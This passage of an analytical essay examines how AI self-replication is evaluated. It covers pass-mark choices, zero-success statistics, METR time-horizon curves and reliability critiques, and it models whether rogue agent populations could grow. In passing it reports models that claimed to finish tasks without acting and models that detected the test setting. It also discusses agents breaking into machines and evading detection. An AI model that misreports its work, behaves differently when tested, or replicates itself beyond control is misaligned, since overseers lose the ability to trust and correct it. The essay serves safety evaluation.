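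The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variants, it reached this mark on nine. If the ten attempts are independent, the success rate at the pass mark follows from

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5,

which gives p = 6.7%.

Suppose a model exactly reached the mark on all twenty families, and replication required one success in each. With only ten attempts at each component, it would complete all twenty with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If it could instead retry each component until it succeeded, it would be certain to finish eventually, after an average of 15 attempts at each, or about 300 in all. Whether it can retry depends on the consequences of the failure. An agent can fill in a rejected form again, but if it loses access to a machine, it may have to repeat everything it had done there.

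A population might also manage without some components. An agent that breaks into machines, as in Palisade Research's test, doesn't need to pass a cloud provider's identity check. People could supply other missing components, and Black and colleagues thought replication could soon become possible with human help.

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on each of the 11, it would pass all of them about once in 275 tries. At 5% each, it would do so about once in 200 trillion tries.

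The average makes the models look closer to replication than they were, because their results were uneven. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. A model that always succeeded on six of the eleven evaluations and 12% of the time on the other five would average 60%, but it would complete all eleven in a row only about once in 40,000 tries.

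### Why evaluators choose a lenient mark

AISI's *RepliBench* announcement explains that the test is meant to support the argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate. Doing every component task doesn't show that a model could replicate from start to finish, and AISI doesn't claim that it does. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the same point about a perfect score, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

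A strict pass mark would be dangerous for this purpose. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time is reliable enough for replacement if each copy gets five attempts. If evaluators ran the task ten times and required at least five successes, this model would fail the test 97% of the time. If they required only one success, it would pass 89% of the time. The lenient mark would also pass some models that could never sustain a population, but those models would then be tested further, whereas failing a dangerous model could lead a company to release it without safeguards.

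METR, then called ARC Evals, used similar reasoning in 2023, when its agents failed tasks that it considered easier than replication. It warned, however, that its results could not rule out replication by the next generation of models. RepliBench breaks replication down further, which makes missing abilities easier to identify but does not show whether a model can combine the separate abilities.

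AI companies turned such tests into thresholds for action. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in early 2024, it counted a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it required further evaluation if the model passed half of the tasks. A model with a true success rate of 6.7% has an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so Anthropic's standard for a single task was almost the same as AISI's. But a model could reach the overall threshold with no chance of passing the other half of the tasks. The threshold was an early warning, and reaching it would not have shown that the model could replicate.

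OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 described a high level of risk partly as the ability to survive and replicate in the wild when given explicit instructions. It did not specify a success rate, so evaluators could disagree about whether an agent that succeeded once in a hundred attempts had this ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI both later gave replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint that prompts more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a group of risks that it studies without setting thresholds. Neither change is evidence that agents had become less likely to succeed at replicating.

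### What zero successes prove

A result of zero is easy to mistake for proof that an agent can't do a task. In Palisade's test, GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs in which it did not refuse. If its true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^47. Setting that probability to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/47) ≈ 6.2%.

The result therefore rules out success rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but a rate of about 6% would be enough for a copy with 16 attempts to replace itself. The same calculation gives the number of failures needed to rule out lower rates.

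| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Attempts per copy at which that rate gives R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 47 | 6.2% | 16 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. If an agent fails all ten, that is good evidence that it doesn't succeed half the time, but weak evidence that it couldn't sustain a population if each copy made five or ten attempts. Evaluators would need hundreds or thousands of runs to rule out the low success rates that matter when each copy can afford many attempts.

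The calculation also assumes that the runs represent what the agent could do. In RepliBench, some models reported finishing tasks without taking any action. Others detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed ethically doubtful. More runs would not show what a model could do if it attempted the whole task or had a better scaffold.

Faulty tasks have a similar effect. If a task has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent may fail it every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from Princeton University, used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

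### From 10% to 99% under a constant risk of failure

The choice of pass mark also affects forecasts. METR measures progress by an agent's time horizon, in human working time, at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert the horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another. Suppose an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls by half each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, much as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is

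T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 10% horizon is 3.3 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of it. The 10% horizon is therefore 229 times as long as the 99% horizon, or 7.8 doublings. Horizons were doubling about every seven months when Ord wrote, so growth of that size would take 55 months.

If a copying attempt would take a human expert eight hours, an agent needs a 50% horizon of only 2.4 hours to have a 10% chance of success, but 552 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work, to have a 99% chance. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. By early 2026, that model's horizon was therefore about five times the lower requirement but still 5.5 doublings short of the higher one. Two people who accepted the same measurement could disagree by years about how close agents were because they required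 different success rates.

### Other curves make the gap larger

Ord's model predicts that the horizon at 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon at 50%. METR measures both, so the prediction can be checked. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18. GPT-5's success rate thus fell more sharply on short tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply.

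METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. Hamilton (2026) also tried a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. The table compares Ord's model, METR's curve and the Weibull curve for GPT-5. All three pass through its measured 50% horizon, and the last two also pass through its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 10% horizon | 99% horizon | Ratio | Doublings | Time at seven months per doubling |
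|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 7.6 hours | 2 minutes | 229 | 7.8 | 55 months |
| METR's logistic curve | 34 hours | 29 seconds | about 4,200 | 12.0 | 84 months |
| Weibull curve | 14 hours | 14 seconds | about 3,500 | 11.8 | 82 months |

On either of the more flexible curves, the difference between a 10% and a 99% pass mark amounts to about seven years of progress at the old rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped defending the constant risk and accepted Hamilton's finding that a declining risk fits every model better.

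These curves' estimates are very uncertain at high success rates. The Weibull and logistic curves in the table give similar 99% horizons because they pass through the same two points. But Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to all of METR's results, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Hamilton found that the two fit the data about equally well because they differ mainly at very high and very low success rates, where there are few data.

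METR does not report a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in fifty were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. Horizons at low success rates are now hard to measure too. By May 2026, METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. If Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 10% horizon would be 40 hours even with a constant risk of failure per hour. The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

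Faster progress would close the gap in fewer months, but the number of doublings needed would be the same. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. At 131 days, the 7.8 doublings needed under constant risk would take 34 months, and the 12 needed on METR's curve would take 52 months. At 89 days, they would take 23 and 35 months.

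Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, part of the gap between 10% and 99% may close faster than a steady doubling time suggests.

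Errors in timing the human experts matter less than the choice of success rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The kind of work can matter nearly as much as the pass mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on agents' performance at real research work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. That is a gap of about five doublings, or about three years if horizons double every seven months. Installing a copy resembles METR's tasks because software can check the result.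 Finding customers and avoiding detection are probably more like the untidy work Naam describes, so a population could be much closer to copying itself than to earning enough to cover its costs.

### Tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail

As with the business tasks that models attempted twenty times, METR's averages include many tasks on which an agent always succeeds or always fails, so retries make no difference. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10, the lenient standard) would be about 67% across the whole group. This is twice its chance of succeeding all ten times (the strict standard), which would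 be about 33%. If it had an even chance on every task, the two figures would be 99.9% and 0.1%, a difference of about a thousandfold.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from a horizon curve alone why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant within each task but differed between tasks, long tasks would on average look safer towards the end. The declining risk that persuaded Ord could therefore come from mixing easy and hard tasks rather than from agents getting safer as they work.

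Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes out of four made METR's 50% horizons about 2.3 times shorter. With a constant risk of failure on each task, Zhao's model predicts that they would be four times shorter. Repeated runs therefore agree with each other more often than they would if the risk were constant. The risk may rise during a task, or tasks of the same length may differ so much in difficulty that an agent nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

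An average success rate of 50% across tasks understates a population's chances if its agents nearly always succeed at copying themselves, and overstates those chances if the agents always fail at it.

### The sceptics' case

The Princeton researchers, among them Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argue that average success is too little to judge whether anyone can depend on an agent. They tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and other assistant work, and had each model attempt each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and on GAIA reliability barely improved.

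Their measure of consistency on a single task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency measure equals 1 if the agent always or never succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It suits a business that needs predictable results, but it doesn't show whether a population would grow. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets the same score, 0.64, as one that succeeds 90% of the time. With four attempts per copy, the first has an R of 0.4 and the second an R of 3.6. An agent whose success rate improves from 10% to 50% becomes less consistent by this measure, while its R rises fivefold.

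Other results are more relevant to self-sustaining populations. Most models performed well even when tools failed or data formats changed, which should help an agent that moves between unfamiliar machines. Many were sensitive to how their instructions were worded, so copies that inherit a wording that works poorly could all fail together. Recent models estimated their overall chances of success better than earlier ones. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which an agent needs to do to decide when to retry.

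The sceptics' argument is strongest when some failures are much more harmful than others. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the severe cases. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look almost perfect on average.

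The same problem affects R. Let f be the chance that an attempt ends in a failure that also destroys the copy making it, for example because the copy shuts down its own server. If nothing else ends the copy, it makes 1/f attempts on average, so that

R = p / f.

An agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts but destroys itself in 20% has an R of 3, while one that succeeds in only 20% but destroys itself in 2% has an R of 10. The second leaves more than three times as many copies, even though its average success rate is only a third as high. The consequences of a failure matter even more if one failure can expose the whole population, as in the calculations based on METR's assessments of rogue agents.

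The Princeton study covered only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and neither benchmark involved agents copying themselves or earning money. It also set the models' randomness to zero where possible, which may make them look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings.

### What each side is trying to find out

Evaluators such as AISI want to know whether they can rule out that a model could replicate. One complete success in realistic conditions would show that they can't, however many earlier attempts had failed. To be more confident that a model is safe, they would need many failed attempts by willing agents with good scaffolds, or proof that the agents lack an ability that replication requires. Higher scores on the separate components would not show whether a model can replicate. AISI lists tests of the whole process in realistic security environments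 as future work.

Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan want to know whether people can leave an agent to work alone. They would need to see agents succeed repeatedly on the same tasks, cope with reworded instructions, recognise their own errors and avoid severe ones. They also want evidence from open-ended work. METR has begun to add such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in the same update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

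Neither side's evidence is enough to calculate R, which also requires a count of the copies lost. Suppose agents made 100 copying attempts on realistic targets and 20 produced a working copy. AISI could no longer rule out replication, while a company looking for a dependable agent would be put off by the 80 failures. If five of those failures destroyed the copy that made the attempt, R would be 4 and the population could grow. If 30 did, R would be 0.67 and the population would die out, even though the success rate would still be 20%.
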